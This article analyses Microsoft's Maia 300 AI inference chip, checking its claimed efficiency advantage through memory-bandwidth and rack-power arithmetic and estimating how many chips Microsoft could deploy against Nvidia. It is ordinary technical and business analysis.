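# What Microsoft's Maia 300 means for Nvidia's position in AI inference

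## What Microsoft announced and what it leaves open

Azure Maia 300 is a chip that Microsoft designed to run artificial-intelligence (AI) models in its own data centres. Microsoft unveiled it on 12 October 2026, along with a plan to make its Maia chips the main hardware behind the AI in its products. Most of that work now runs on chips that Microsoft buys from Nvidia, the dominant supplier. The plan therefore raised the question of whether Nvidia will soon lose much of its business in chips for running AI models, first at Microsoft and then perhaps elsewhere. TechRadar, a technology news site, asked whether big cloud companies that follow Google in building their own chips could burst an AI bubble centred on Nvidia.

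Neither question has a direct answer. The first step is to establish what Microsoft promised, since press accounts differ. The second is to examine its claim that Maia 300 does more work per unit of electricity than rival systems, because without some such advantage Microsoft would have little reason to switch. If the claim roughly holds, the number of chips Microsoft can obtain and power limits how many Nvidia purchases they could replace, and that limit can be used to estimate Nvidia's lost revenue. The last step is to consider how investors and analysts reacted and whether the bubble argument works, since that argument depends on the loss being large.

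### Running a model and training one

The model behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers feed the model enormous quantities of text and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Inference means using the trained model, with its weights fixed, to respond to users. Examples include summarising a meeting in Microsoft Teams and suggesting a line of code in GitHub Copilot.

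Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. A request goes through two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results. In the second, called decode, the model produces its response one token at a time, and at each step the chip has to fetch the weights and the stored results from memory again. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that this traffic slows the work down. Descriptions of inference chips therefore discuss memory as much as arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast memory beside the processor that holds the weights. Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can move to and from its memory, measured in terabytes per second.

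A company pays for a training run once per model, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. TechInformed (2026) called this "the recurring cost of generating tokens at scale" and argued that Microsoft's long-term economics depend less on any single training run than on what inference costs week after week. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the 2025 financial year, for training and deployment together. Small savings on each response add up. In an invented example, a service that gave a billion responses a day at a tenth of a cent each would cost $1 million a day, and a chip that cut that by 30 per cent would save about $110 million a year. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs on their own, raise the cost further because one instruction can set off many calls to the model.

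This work runs on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). They handle both training and inference, they run almost any model, and anyone with the money can buy them. The biggest buyers include the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta.

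Hyperscalers also design their own accelerators and pay a contract manufacturer to make them. An in-house chip only has to suit its owner, which knows roughly which models the chip will run and can leave out whatever they don't need. The owner also avoids paying a chip vendor's profit margin. But it has to fund the design team and software itself, and if models change in a way the designers did not foresee, it is left with chips that may no longer suit them. Designing a chip in-house makes sense only at very high volume, and inference for Microsoft's own products is among the highest-volume workloads in computing.

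### The wording of 12 October

Microsoft unveiled Maia 300 at the San Jose summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre hardware, according to a Yahoo Finance report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026). Scott Guthrie, the executive vice-president for cloud and AI, set out the plan in a blog post titled "Microsoft to expand Azure Maia system to multi-gigawatt deployments". Rani Borkar and Saurabh Dighe published a technical companion the same day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the plan the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon" in a post on X quoted in Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) gave cost savings as a motive.

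In his post, Guthrie commits Microsoft to expanding its Maia chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027 and to making Maia "the primary inference system for Microsoft products and services". Data-centre companies describe size in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because electricity is often what they run short of. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026), an AFP report, puts several gigawatts at roughly the output of several large nuclear reactors.

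The second commitment is heavily qualified. It covers the Maia family rather than one chip. *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip* (Kanchwala, 2026) says Maia 300 itself will become the primary system, but *Microsoft Maia 300 Shifts AI Competition to Integrated Inference* (Frontier, 2026), which cites Microsoft's own post, applies the commitment to the whole multigenerational line, as do Deutscher and AFP. Previous-generation chips already in service therefore count towards the goal, and presumably towards the gigawatts too.

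The commitment also covers inference only. Nothing in it touches the chips on which Microsoft or its partners train models.

Microsoft has no present plan to extend "Microsoft products and services" to renting Maia chips to outside customers of Azure, its cloud business, according to a Bloomberg report that 李 relayed for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *报道：微软明年将大规模部署自研AI芯片，目标推理效率提升40%*. Google and Amazon do rent out their in-house chips. Borkar, who runs Microsoft's data-centre hardware business, told Bloomberg that the company's own AI services are already big enough that it wants to serve itself first. Customers who rent accelerators on Azure will therefore still be using chips designed by other companies.

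That boundary is less clear than it sounds, though, because Guthrie expects Microsoft Foundry, where outside developers pay to use AI models, to start running on Maia by the end of 2026. A developer who buys tokens through Foundry may then be using a Maia chip without renting one. How much demand falls inside "products and services" depends a good deal on how much Foundry traffic Microsoft moves to Maia.

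"Primary" is the vaguest word of all. It could mean more than half of the tokens, more than half of the power, or just the largest single source. In Deutscher's paraphrase, Maia will become primary "over time". Nvidia's business at Microsoft could still grow if that happened. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia's chips now do 90 of every 100 units of Microsoft's inference. If the total rose to 250 units and Maia took 60 per cent of it, the remaining 100 units could still go to Nvidia, more than the 90 it is assumed to have now. The verb in the title of McCallion (2026), *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative*, fits only if weaning can be partial.

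"From 2027" refers only to the start of the large deployments. Microsoft could take years longer to get several gigawatts running.

### From Maia 100 to Maia 300

Microsoft announced Maia 100 in November 2023 to power Copilot, its AI assistant, and the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. It also planned to use the chip for training, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*. Microsoft said then that the chips would start to reach its data centres in early 2024, alongside products from industry partners. The 2026 promise is fairly similar, but adds the word "primary". Yet Nvidia's GPUs remain the main source of Microsoft's inference capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 李, which is a reason for some skepticism about Microsoft's stated plans for Maia.

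Maia 200, which followed in January 2026, is better evidence because it is in use. Microsoft dropped the dual purpose and presented it as an accelerator built for inference. In *Maia 200*, Guthrie invited developers, start-ups and academics to try a software kit for the chip that supports PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models. By October the chip was running in the United States, Europe and Australia and serving Copilot in production. It runs models from OpenAI, Microsoft's own MAI models and leading open-source ones. That range matters because Microsoft's products rely on OpenAI, so an accelerator that could run only Microsoft's own models would be no substitute for GPUs. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant, and Foundry are due to start using Maia 200 by the end of the year.

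Microsoft has changed how it describes Maia's role since the January launch. Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026), a commercial analyst's paper from February, stressed that Microsoft did not present the chip as a blanket replacement for the other accelerators in Azure. Microsoft would run a mixed fleet, using Maia where it could tune the software closely to the hardware, and chips from Nvidia and AMD, the second-largest seller of GPUs, elsewhere. Eight months later, Maia was to be the primary system. That is consistent with a mixed fleet, but it changes which chip is the default for Microsoft's own products. This change is probably the part of the October announcement that matters most to Nvidia.

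Maia 300 is due to enter production use in 2027. It combines four computing chiplets (small chips that work together as one processor) with eight stacks of HBM. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, makes the computing chiplets on its two-nanometre process. The memory holds 288 gigabytes, as much as Nvidia's flagship accelerator, Rubin, but Deutscher puts its bandwidth about 20 per cent below Rubin's. Microsoft tries to compensate by moving less data. The chip keeps what data it can in a small, fast cache on the computing chiplets, sends the rest to the nearest memory stack, and stores numbers in compressed formats.

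Microsoft will install the chips in racks, cabinets of linked accelerators that work as one system. A Maia 300 rack holds 96 chips, draws up to 167 kilowatts and, Microsoft expects, will produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. It has twice as many chips, so the improvement per chip is up to three and a half times. A custom network based on Ethernet, the common standard for connecting computers, links the racks into groups of 12,288 accelerators. Maia 300 uses this network both within and between racks, and the results of the prefill phase can pass to the chips that handle decode without leaving the network, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Most systems use one kind of connection inside a rack and another between racks. Most of the Maia 300 systems are liquid-cooled, but Microsoft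 says they can also run in older, air-cooled buildings, which would widen the choice of sites.

The Maia 300 is not in production service yet. Its performance figures, including the claim of 40 per cent more tokens per megawatt than leading GPU-based systems, are Microsoft's projections.

### Where Nvidia starts from

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market is hard to pin down. Mizuho Securities estimated in 2024 that it was between 70 and 95 per cent. Measuring it is difficult partly because in-house chips are never sold. When Google fills a data centre with its own accelerators, Nvidia's share of accelerator sales doesn't change, even though its share of computing falls. In September 2026, 李 reported a JPMorgan forecast that custom chips would overtake GPUs in shipments in 2027. Shipment counts ignore price, however, so Nvidia could fall behind in shipments and still earn most of the revenue.

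AFP describes Nvidia as having a "near-lock" on the chips used for training. Inference is more open, with AMD, Amazon and Google all bringing out products for it. Inference also suits in-house designs better, because a company serving its own applications knows what the chip will have to do, whereas researchers training new models keep changing their methods and want more flexible hardware.

Demand for inference is also growing quickly as businesses adopt assistants and agents. If hyperscalers met most of that growth with their own chips, Nvidia could keep nearly all of the training market and still miss much of the expansion. Microsoft would be a significant loss because it started on in-house chips later than Google and Amazon, and so has had more inference left on Nvidia's hardware to move. Meta also plans to deploy its own chip in the first half of 2027, Wallstreetcn reported in September.

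Nvidia loses a sale to Maia only when Maia does work that Microsoft would otherwise have bought Nvidia chips to do, which is what displacement means here. Using Maia for extra work that Microsoft could not have powered or afforded on GPUs does not reduce Nvidia's sales.

### What is on the record

Microsoft has given few of the numbers needed to estimate the displacement. One widely repeated figure is hard to classify because accounts of it differ. Kitson (2026), in *Microsoft Maia 300 chip to reduce dependence on Nvidia*, writes that Microsoft plans to install more than a million of the chips by next year, while 정 (2026), in *MS, 엔비디아 의존 줄인다⋯자체 AI 칩 '마이아 300' 공개*, citing Reuters, writes that Microsoft said it could deploy that many from next year. These are very different schedules, so the table lists the figure as reported. The missing name in the efficiency comparison is also odd because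 Microsoft compared Maia 200 with Amazon's and Google's chips by name in January.

| Matter | Microsoft has stated | The press has reported | Nobody has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Maia will be the primary inference system for Microsoft's products and services | Nvidia's GPUs still supply most of Microsoft's inference, and Microsoft has no plan to rent out Maia chips (Bloomberg, relayed by 李) | What share of inference "primary" means, and by when |
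| Scale | Multi-gigawatt deployments starting in 2027 | More than a million chips (Kitson; 정, citing Reuters) | Volumes for each year and each generation |
| Efficiency | 40 per cent more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems" | The comparison is probably with Nvidia's products (Deutscher) | The system Microsoft used for the comparison |
| Cost | No figure | Saving money is a motive (Reuters) | The price of a chip or a rack |

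## Checking the claim of 40 per cent more tokens per megawatt

Nobody outside Microsoft can rerun the comparison behind the 40 per cent claim because, as Reuters noted, the company did not name the "leading GPU-based systems" it used. Outsiders can still check whether the figure is plausible, because the specifications of Maia 300 and Nvidia's racks limit how fast each can produce tokens.

### Why memory bandwidth limits decoding

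During decode, an accelerator multiplies the model's weights by numbers that represent the text so far. The weights of a large model don't fit in the processor's small on-chip memory, so the accelerator has to fetch them from HBM again for every token.

Suppose that a model uses 50 gigabytes (GB) of weights for each token. Engineers call these the active weights, because many large models are "mixtures of experts" in which a token passes through only some parts of the model. Maia 300 can read up to 18 terabytes, or 18,000 GB, per second:

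18,000 ÷ 50 = 360 reads of the active weights per second

A single user of that chip could get at most 360 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. When Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026, it gave the chip's bandwidth as 22 TB/s, which would allow at most 440 tokens a second. The GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 racks, the generation before Rubin, have a bandwidth of 8 TB/s, which would allow at most 160.

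The chip's arithmetic speed sets a far higher limit. Each weight takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. If the chip stores every weight in four bits, 50 GB holds 100 billion weights, so each token takes about 200 billion operations. Maia 300's peak speed with four-bit numbers is 13.8 petaflops, or 13.8 million billion operations a second, enough for 69,000 tokens. With one user, the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

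Operators reduce this waste by batching: the chip reads the weights once and applies them to the requests of many users. Batching doesn't remove the memory limit, though, because the chip also has to read each user's stored intermediate results, known as the key-value cache. Say each of 64 users has a cache of half a gigabyte. One step then requires 50 GB of weights and 32 GB of caches. The chip can do about 220 such steps a second, for a total of some 14,000 tokens. Adding users raises the total, but never past 36,000, since every token needs its own half-gigabyte read. That is still only about half of what the arithmetic units could support. (In a mixture-of-experts model the weights to be read grow as well, because different users' tokens go to different experts.)

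Prefill is the opposite case because the whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can read the weights once and use them on thousands of tokens. For a 10,000-token prompt, Maia 300 takes about 0.003 seconds to read the 50 GB of weights and at least 0.14 seconds to do the arithmetic. A chip with faster arithmetic therefore finishes prefill sooner, almost regardless of its memory.

An accelerator thus has no single number of tokens per megawatt. The figure depends on the mix of prefill and decode, how many users share a batch, and how long their conversations are. Dighe and Levin (2026), two Microsoft chip executives, make a similar point about the previous chip in their post *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, writing that moving data often limits inference more than peak arithmetic does.

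### How Maia 300 tries to save power

Most of Maia 300's improvement over Maia 200 is in memory. ServerNews' *Microsoft представила ИИ-ускорители Azure Maia 300* (2026) gives its rated power as 950 watts, while ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives 750 watts for Maia 200. Memory bandwidth rose from 7 to 18 TB/s, but peak four-bit arithmetic rose only from 10.1 to 13.8 petaflops. Per watt of chip power, bandwidth roughly doubled and arithmetic improved by about 8 per cent. Favouring bandwidth is sensible for decode but does little for prefill.

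Microsoft also divided the chip by function. The computing chiplets use a two-nanometre process, which lowers the energy needed for each calculation. Reuters reported that other chiplets, which handle jobs such as moving data off the processor, use cheaper three-nanometre technology. *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) adds that the memory controllers are also on separate dies.

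The memory is HBM4, the newest generation. Software on Maia 200 could not distinguish between parts of the memory, but on Maia 300 it can place data in the stack nearest to the computing chiplet that needs it. Moving data a shorter distance takes less time and energy. Programmers have more to do, though, because badly placed data would lose the benefit.

The cache on the computing chiplets is static random-access memory (SRAM), which takes up a lot of silicon area. The cache is too small to hold a large model. Maia 200 has 272 megabytes of SRAM, so storing 50 gigabytes of weights in SRAM would take more than 180 chips. SRAM saves power mainly by keeping intermediate results and frequently used parts of the cache close to the arithmetic units.

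The number format matters at least as much. MXFP4 stores each number in four bits, and small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. This cuts the data the chip has to move by almost three-quarters compared with the 16-bit formats common in training. Peddie also lists storage formats of less than three bits, which the hardware converts before doing the arithmetic. If the 100 billion weights in the example took three bits each, they would fill 37.5 GB instead of 50, and the ceiling would rise from 360 reads a second to 480 with the same memory. In a passage that Deutscher quotes from *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*, Borkar and Dighe (2026) argue that the smaller formats make room for larger models, longer contexts and more sessions on the same power. However, rounding the weights too coarsely can make the model's answers worse.

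Few large models run on a single accelerator. Operators divide each layer among several chips, so that each reads only its share of the weights, but the chips must combine their results after every layer. If eight Maia 300s split the 50 GB evenly, each would read 6.25 GB per token and the ceiling would rise to 2,880 tokens a second, before accounting for the time they spent communicating. Microsoft keeps this splitting inside a rack, where six switch chips connect all 96 accelerators. Because the same network continues between racks, the accelerators need no separate network card. Dighe and Levin, discussing the similar arrangement in Maia 200, say that building the network controller into the chip avoids the power and cost of external cards.

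The shared network also makes it easier for Microsoft to divide accelerators between prefill and decode, and to change the split to suit the work. A service that reads long documents would get more accelerators for prefill, and a chat service would get more for decode. This should reduce the number of chips drawing power while idle.

The rack's 96 chips are rated at about 91 kilowatts in total, but the whole rack draws up to 167. Host processors, ordinary memory, storage, switches, cooling equipment and power conversion losses presumably account for most of the other 76. An efficient chip can therefore be part of a much less efficient rack, which is one reason to compare whole racks.

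### Comparing Maia 300 with Nvidia's racks

In the table below, the Maia 200 specifications come from Dighe and Levin, and the Maia 300 specifications from ServerNews. Reuters reported the GB300 rack's power, and the hardware site 3dtested lists the four-bit speed of the rack's GPU. The remaining specifications for GB300 and Rubin come from Nvidia.

The power figures for the Maia 200 and Rubin racks are less certain. Microsoft says a Maia 300 rack delivers up to seven times the output of a Maia 200 rack and, as Peddie reports, more than 2.5 times the performance per watt. These figures imply that the new rack draws about 2.8 times as much power (7 ÷ 2.5), which puts the 48-chip Maia 200 rack near 60 kilowatts. The range of 190 to 230 kilowatts for a Rubin rack is an assumption, because its power depends on how the operator configures it.

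| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | Nvidia GB300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth per chip | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Peak four-bit arithmetic per chip | 10.1 petaflops | 13.8 petaflops | 15 petaflops | 50 petaflops |
| Reads of 50 GB per second | 140 | 360 | 160 | 440 |
| Chips per rack | 48 | 96 | 72 | 72 |
| Rack power | about 60 kW (implied) | up to 167 kW | about 142 kW | 190–230 kW (assumed) |
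| Bandwidth per kW of rack power | 5.6 TB/s | 10.3 TB/s | 4.1 TB/s | 6.9–8.3 TB/s |
| Peak arithmetic per kW of rack power | 8.1 petaflops | 7.9 petaflops | 7.6 petaflops | 15.7–18.9 petaflops |

Chip for chip, Rubin is ahead of Maia 300 on bandwidth and far ahead on arithmetic. Per kilowatt the picture changes. Maia 300 packs more chips into less power, and on these numbers its rack has 2.5 times the bandwidth per kilowatt of a GB300 rack and between 1.2 and 1.5 times that of a Rubin rack. In arithmetic per kilowatt it is about level with GB300 and has roughly half of what Rubin offers. (Nvidia's figure of 50 petaflops is for inference. It gives 35 for training, and on that number Rubin's lead would be smaller but still clear.)

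These are peak specifications, and real software achieves only part of that performance. An operator that writes its own software for a few models may get closer to the peak than one running general-purpose code, which would help Microsoft. But Nvidia has had much longer to tune its software.

### Which system Microsoft could have meant

GB300 is an obvious candidate, since Reuters described it as Nvidia's most recent rack. A megawatt powers about seven GB300 racks but only six Maia 300 racks. If the six are to produce 40 per cent more tokens than the seven, each Maia rack must do considerably more than 1.4 times the work:

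1.4 × 167 ÷ 142 = 1.65 times the output per rack

1.65 × 72 ÷ 96 = 1.23 times the output per chip

That looks achievable. Each Maia 300 chip has 2.25 times the bandwidth of a GB300 GPU and slightly less four-bit arithmetic capacity, and an advantage of 1.23 falls between those two ratios. At rack level, the specifications would allow Maia 300 about 2.5 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 on work that is all decode, and nearly the same number on work that is all prefill. If a workload kept a GB300 rack busy with prefill for a little over half the time and with decode for the rest, Maia 300 would produce about 40 per cent more tokens per megawatt on it.

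If the comparison was with Rubin, the sum depends on what a Rubin rack draws:

| Assumed power of a Rubin rack | Maia 300 output per rack, if the 40 per cent holds | Maia 300 output per chip, if the 40 per cent holds |
|---|---|---|
| 190 kW | 1.23 times Rubin's | 0.92 times Rubin's |
| 230 kW | 1.02 times Rubin's | 0.76 times Rubin's |

Maia 300 wouldn't have to beat Rubin chip for chip to deliver 40 per cent more tokens per megawatt, but it would need favourable conditions. With Rubin at 190 kilowatts, the two are close enough in bandwidth per kilowatt that Maia 300 would lead by only about 24 per cent even on pure decode, unless better software or smaller number formats got more out of its hardware. With Rubin at 230 kilowatts, Maia 300's lead on decode could reach 50 per cent, but a modest amount of prefill would pull the average below 40 per cent because Rubin is so much faster at arithmetic.

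GB300 therefore fits the claim more easily than Rubin does, though this is an inference from specifications. "GPU-based" could also cover systems from AMD.

The choice of baseline matters because Maia 300 enters production in 2027, when the alternative for a new data centre will be Rubin, which Microsoft is also buying. On paper, a Rubin rack has 1.7 to 2.1 times the bandwidth per kilowatt of a GB300 rack, and more than twice the arithmetic. If real performance follows the specifications even loosely, a chip that beats GB300 by 40 per cent on a mixed workload would trail Rubin on that workload. Maia 300 might then lead Rubin only on decode-heavy work, and Microsoft would have an efficiency reason to keep prefill-heavy work on Nvidia's chips. If Microsoft did measure against Rubin, Maia 300 is the better use of scarce power for the work it tested.

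Maia 300 could still be worth deploying even if it were less efficient than Rubin, provided it was cheap enough, but Microsoft has not published a price.

### The clash with Microsoft's earlier figures

Microsoft has made two other efficiency claims that ought to fit with this one. It says that Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs, according to Chiappetta (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*. It also says that Maia 300 delivers more than 2.5 times the performance per watt of Maia 200. If all the comparisons used the same GPUs and the same work, the advantage of Maia 300 over GPUs would be

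1.7 × 2.5 = 4.25 times

Microsoft claims that Maia 300 produces 1.4 times as many tokens per megawatt, compared with 1.7 times for the chip it replaces. If both figures came from the same test, Maia 300 would be less efficient than its predecessor, so the tests must have differed.

The two comparisons may have used different GPUs. If the work was the same in both, the GPU systems behind the 40 per cent claim would have to be about three times as efficient as those behind the 1.7 figure. A step from one Nvidia generation to the next might account for much of that. On the specifications above, the step from GB300 to Rubin is a gain of roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times, which probably wouldn't cover the whole gap, though a step from an older GPU might.

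The two figures almost certainly come from different workloads as well. Chiappetta reports the 1.7 figure only for core AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork. Microsoft knows those features well, runs them in enormous volume and can tune its software for them. It also decides which features to move to Maia first, and would naturally begin with the ones that suit the chip. The ratio is therefore weak evidence for the next workload it moves. The 40 per cent figure may be lower because it covers a wider or harder range of work, which would make it more useful than the 1.7 figure.

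There is also some reason to doubt the 2.5. It goes with Microsoft's claim of a sevenfold gain in output per rack, which the hardware alone doesn't explain. The new rack has about five times the bandwidth of the old one and 2.7 times the arithmetic capacity. Larger memory, which allows bigger batches, and a better network could explain some of the remaining gain. Smaller number formats could too. Going from four-bit to three-bit storage would multiply the decode ceiling by 1.33, and five times 1.33 is nearly seven. If Microsoft gave the new chip that advantage in the comparison, part of the gain came from rounding the model's numbers more coarsely.

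Each of the three figures could be accurate for its own test, but they can't be combined. The 1.7 figure for a chip already in service does not confirm the 1.4 projected for its successor.

### What outsiders have seen so far

InfoQ reported that engineers who run such systems had questioned the tokens-per-watt claim that Microsoft led its announcement with. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, raised the more basic problem that nobody outside Microsoft has tested the chip.

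There is somewhat more evidence for Maia 200. Microsoft presented measurements of the chip in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference where companies describe new processors. According to ServeTheHome, the chip came very close to its theoretical maximum in matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a model's arithmetic. In attention, the step in which a model reads its key-value cache, it reached an effective peak of 1.65 petaflops, far below its headline speed of about 10 petaflops. The gap shows how far a headline speed can be from the speed of a particular operation. It isn't damning, since attention involves a lot of data movement and may have used a more precise number format.

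Microsoft also measured how fast the accelerators exchange data. In an operation that combines results from many chips, they reached almost 1.3 TB/s, close to the 1.4 TB/s limit in each direction that Dighe and Levin give for the chip's network connection. The hardware therefore seems to work about as designed. But these are Microsoft's own measurements of separate operations. They don't show how many tokens a complete model produces per megawatt, and they don't include a rival system.

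### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison would run the same model on both systems, with the same answer quality and response speed. Response speed can affect the result more than the choice of chip. In the earlier example, Maia 300 served 64 users at about 220 tokens a second each, for a total of about 14,000. With 256 users, the total would rise to about 26,000, but each user would get only 100. Since the chip would draw roughly the same power, serving each user at less than half the speed would raise tokens per megawatt by more than 80 per cent, about twice the advantage Microsoft claims over GPUs.

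Context length has a similar effect. If longer documents or conversations increased each of the 64 users' caches from 0.5 GB to 2 GB, total output would fall from 14,000 tokens a second to about 6,500. A test with short prompts would therefore give little idea of how either system would perform with agents, which tend to accumulate long histories.

The chips being compared also need to use the same precision (the number of bits for each value), or at least give equally accurate answers. Maia 200 runs four-bit arithmetic eight times as fast as BF16, a common 16-bit format. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* warned that customers who need 16-bit precision for good results might find the chip too slow and have to use more expensive GPUs. A four-bit comparison favours chips designed mainly for small formats, which is reasonable for many services as long as the model still answers well.

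Tokens per megawatt also depend on where power is measured. A Maia 300 rack draws 1.74 kilowatts per accelerator, but the chip itself is rated at only 0.95, so using the chip's rated power would make it appear to produce about 80 per cent more tokens per megawatt than using the rack's power. Measuring the whole building would add chillers and electrical losses. Liquid carries away more than 80 per cent of the rack's heat, according to Peddie, and in an older, air-cooled building the operator has to add a heat-exchanger unit. The same rack could be less efficient there than in a building with its own water supply for cooling.

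Even a perfect measurement of tokens per megawatt would leave out cost. A hypothetical rack that costs $3 million, lasts five years and draws 167 kilowatts around the clock would cost $600,000 a year in hardware and about $117,000 in electricity, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Getting 40 per cent more tokens from each unit of electricity would reduce the total cost per token by less than 5 per cent, if the hardware cost per token stayed the same. Efficiency is worth much more to a company that cannot get enough power, because it can sell more tokens from the same site. But whether Maia saves money depends on the total cost per token, including the chip's design and software. Dighe and Levin put Maia 200 at 30 per cent better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet in January 2026, but Microsoft has given no such figure for Maia 300.

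Public benchmarks already cover much of this. In MLPerf Inference, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, companies run the same models to a set accuracy. Some of the tests limit response time, and measuring power is optional. InferenceMAX, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025, plots each system's output against the speed users experience, and estimates tokens per megawatt and cost per token. It initially covered GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Microsoft did not enter Maia 100 in the MLPerf Inference rounds published through 2025, although its Azure business has submitted results for Nvidia GPUs. A company that doesn't sell its chip has little commercial reason to submit results for it. Microsoft could settle most of the argument by submitting a Maia 300 rack or by naming the system it compared Maia 300 with.

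## Working out how many chips Microsoft could deploy

However efficient Maia 300 proves to be, it can cost Nvidia sales only if Microsoft installs it in large numbers. Microsoft's published commitment is in gigawatts rather than chips, but the power of a 96-chip rack, up to 167 kilowatts, allows a conversion:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 167 kW = about 5,990 racks

5,990 × 96 = about 575,000 chips per gigawatt

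This assumes that the racks get all the electricity, but cooling and power conversion take a share. Power usage effectiveness is the building's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. At a ratio of 1.2, a reasonable assumption for a modern site, one gigawatt supports about 480,000 chips, and at 1.4, which is more typical of an older building, about 410,000. Storage and ordinary servers elsewhere in the building lower the number further. But 167 kilowatts is the rack's maximum, so an operator that plans around typical use can fit more racks on the same supply. The estimates below use 480,000, which could easily be 15 per cent off in either direction.

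"Multi-gigawatt" has to mean at least two gigawatts, but Microsoft has not said whether it is counting the power of whole buildings or only the racks. Using two gigawatts entirely for Maia 300 would take about 960,000 chips if the figure covers whole buildings, and 1.15 million if it covers only the racks.

### Where the 300,000 and the million come from

Both reported figures for planned Maia 300 production first appeared in an article that The Information, a technology news site, published on 10 August 2026, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the plans. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft plans to unveil next-generation AI chip in September, The Information reports* (2026), Microsoft was negotiating with TSMC for capacity to make more than 300,000 Maia 300s for delivery in 2027. Microsoft ultimately aimed for more than a million, but no date was given for that target.

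The smaller order, of 300,000 chips, would fill 3,125 racks and draw about 0.5 gigawatts, or 0.6 with a 20 per cent overhead. A million chips would fill about 10,400 racks and draw 1.7 gigawatts, or 2.1 with the overhead. A million chips would therefore roughly match the smallest reading of "multi-gigawatt", while the smaller order would be far below it.

In October, Reuters put a date on the one-million figure, reporting that Microsoft planned to deploy "potentially more than a million" of the chips in 2027. It attributed the plan to the company. Kitson repeated the number without "potentially", presenting a possibility as a plan. A day after the announcement, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Just Took Its Biggest Step Toward Independence From Nvidia* that Microsoft had not confirmed the figure. Reuters had interviewed Rani Borkar but did not attribute the number to her or to anyone else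 by name, so it may have come from a company briefing.

Microsoft's on-the-record statements are vaguer. In August, Andrew Wall, general manager of Azure Maia, said that the company doesn't share production volumes and that the reported figures "don't reflect the scale of our program". He also told Barron's that he expected Maia deployments to support gigawatts of AI workloads, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *微軟自研AI晶片Maia 300擴產 傳台積電奪逾30萬顆大單* (2026). Together, the remarks suggest that Microsoft already had more than 300,000 chips in mind, though not necessarily for 2027.

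Microsoft could have raised its order between August and October, since it was still negotiating. But tripling an order for the following year means securing three times as many wafers and three times as much memory and packaging. In August, The Information's sources said Microsoft hoped to persuade big cloud customers such as Anthropic to use the chip, but in October Borkar said Microsoft would serve itself first. A larger order would therefore have to depend on much higher expectations for Microsoft's own products.

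Counting Maia 200 doesn't close the gap. Sina Finance's *微软准备在数据中心大规模部署自研芯片 规模达数吉瓦* (2026) applies the gigawatts to Maia chips in general, while Reuters applies them to Maia 300. But Microsoft had made only tens of thousands of Maia 200s by August. At about 1.25 kilowatts of rack power each, even 90,000 would draw only about 0.11 gigawatts. Later chips could contribute far more, and Guthrie wrote in January that Microsoft was already designing future generations of Maia.

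The simplest explanation is that deployment runs past 2027. Microsoft could receive about 300,000 chips that year and the rest afterwards, which fits both the August article and Guthrie's "starting in 2027". This fits less well with Reuters' "next year", unless the million was a best case. For 2027 alone, 300,000 looks like a sensible central estimate, and a million is closer to an upper limit.

A million chips in one year would mean installing about 29 racks a day from 1 January, or 57 a day if deliveries began in July. Installation may be quick, since IT Pro reported that Maia 200 could go from delivery to deployment within days. A million is also a plausible number for the industry. Anthropic alone has deals to use a million of Amazon's and Google's in-house chips, according to *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard. It would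 still be an enormous increase for Microsoft.

### What could limit supply

The Information's sources warned that component supplies and the talks with TSMC could hold the plan back. Designing its own chip lets Microsoft avoid the queue for Nvidia's products, but several of Nvidia's suppliers also supply Microsoft.

The table gives rough quantities. Microsoft has not published the sizes of the parts, so the wafer figures rest on assumptions explained below the table. The power figures include the 20 per cent overhead.

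| What Microsoft needs | For 300,000 chips | For a million chips | Competition with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-nanometre wafers | about 5,700 | about 19,000 | Limited, because Rubin uses a three-nanometre process |
| Packaging wafers | about 20,000 | about 67,000 | Direct, at TSMC |
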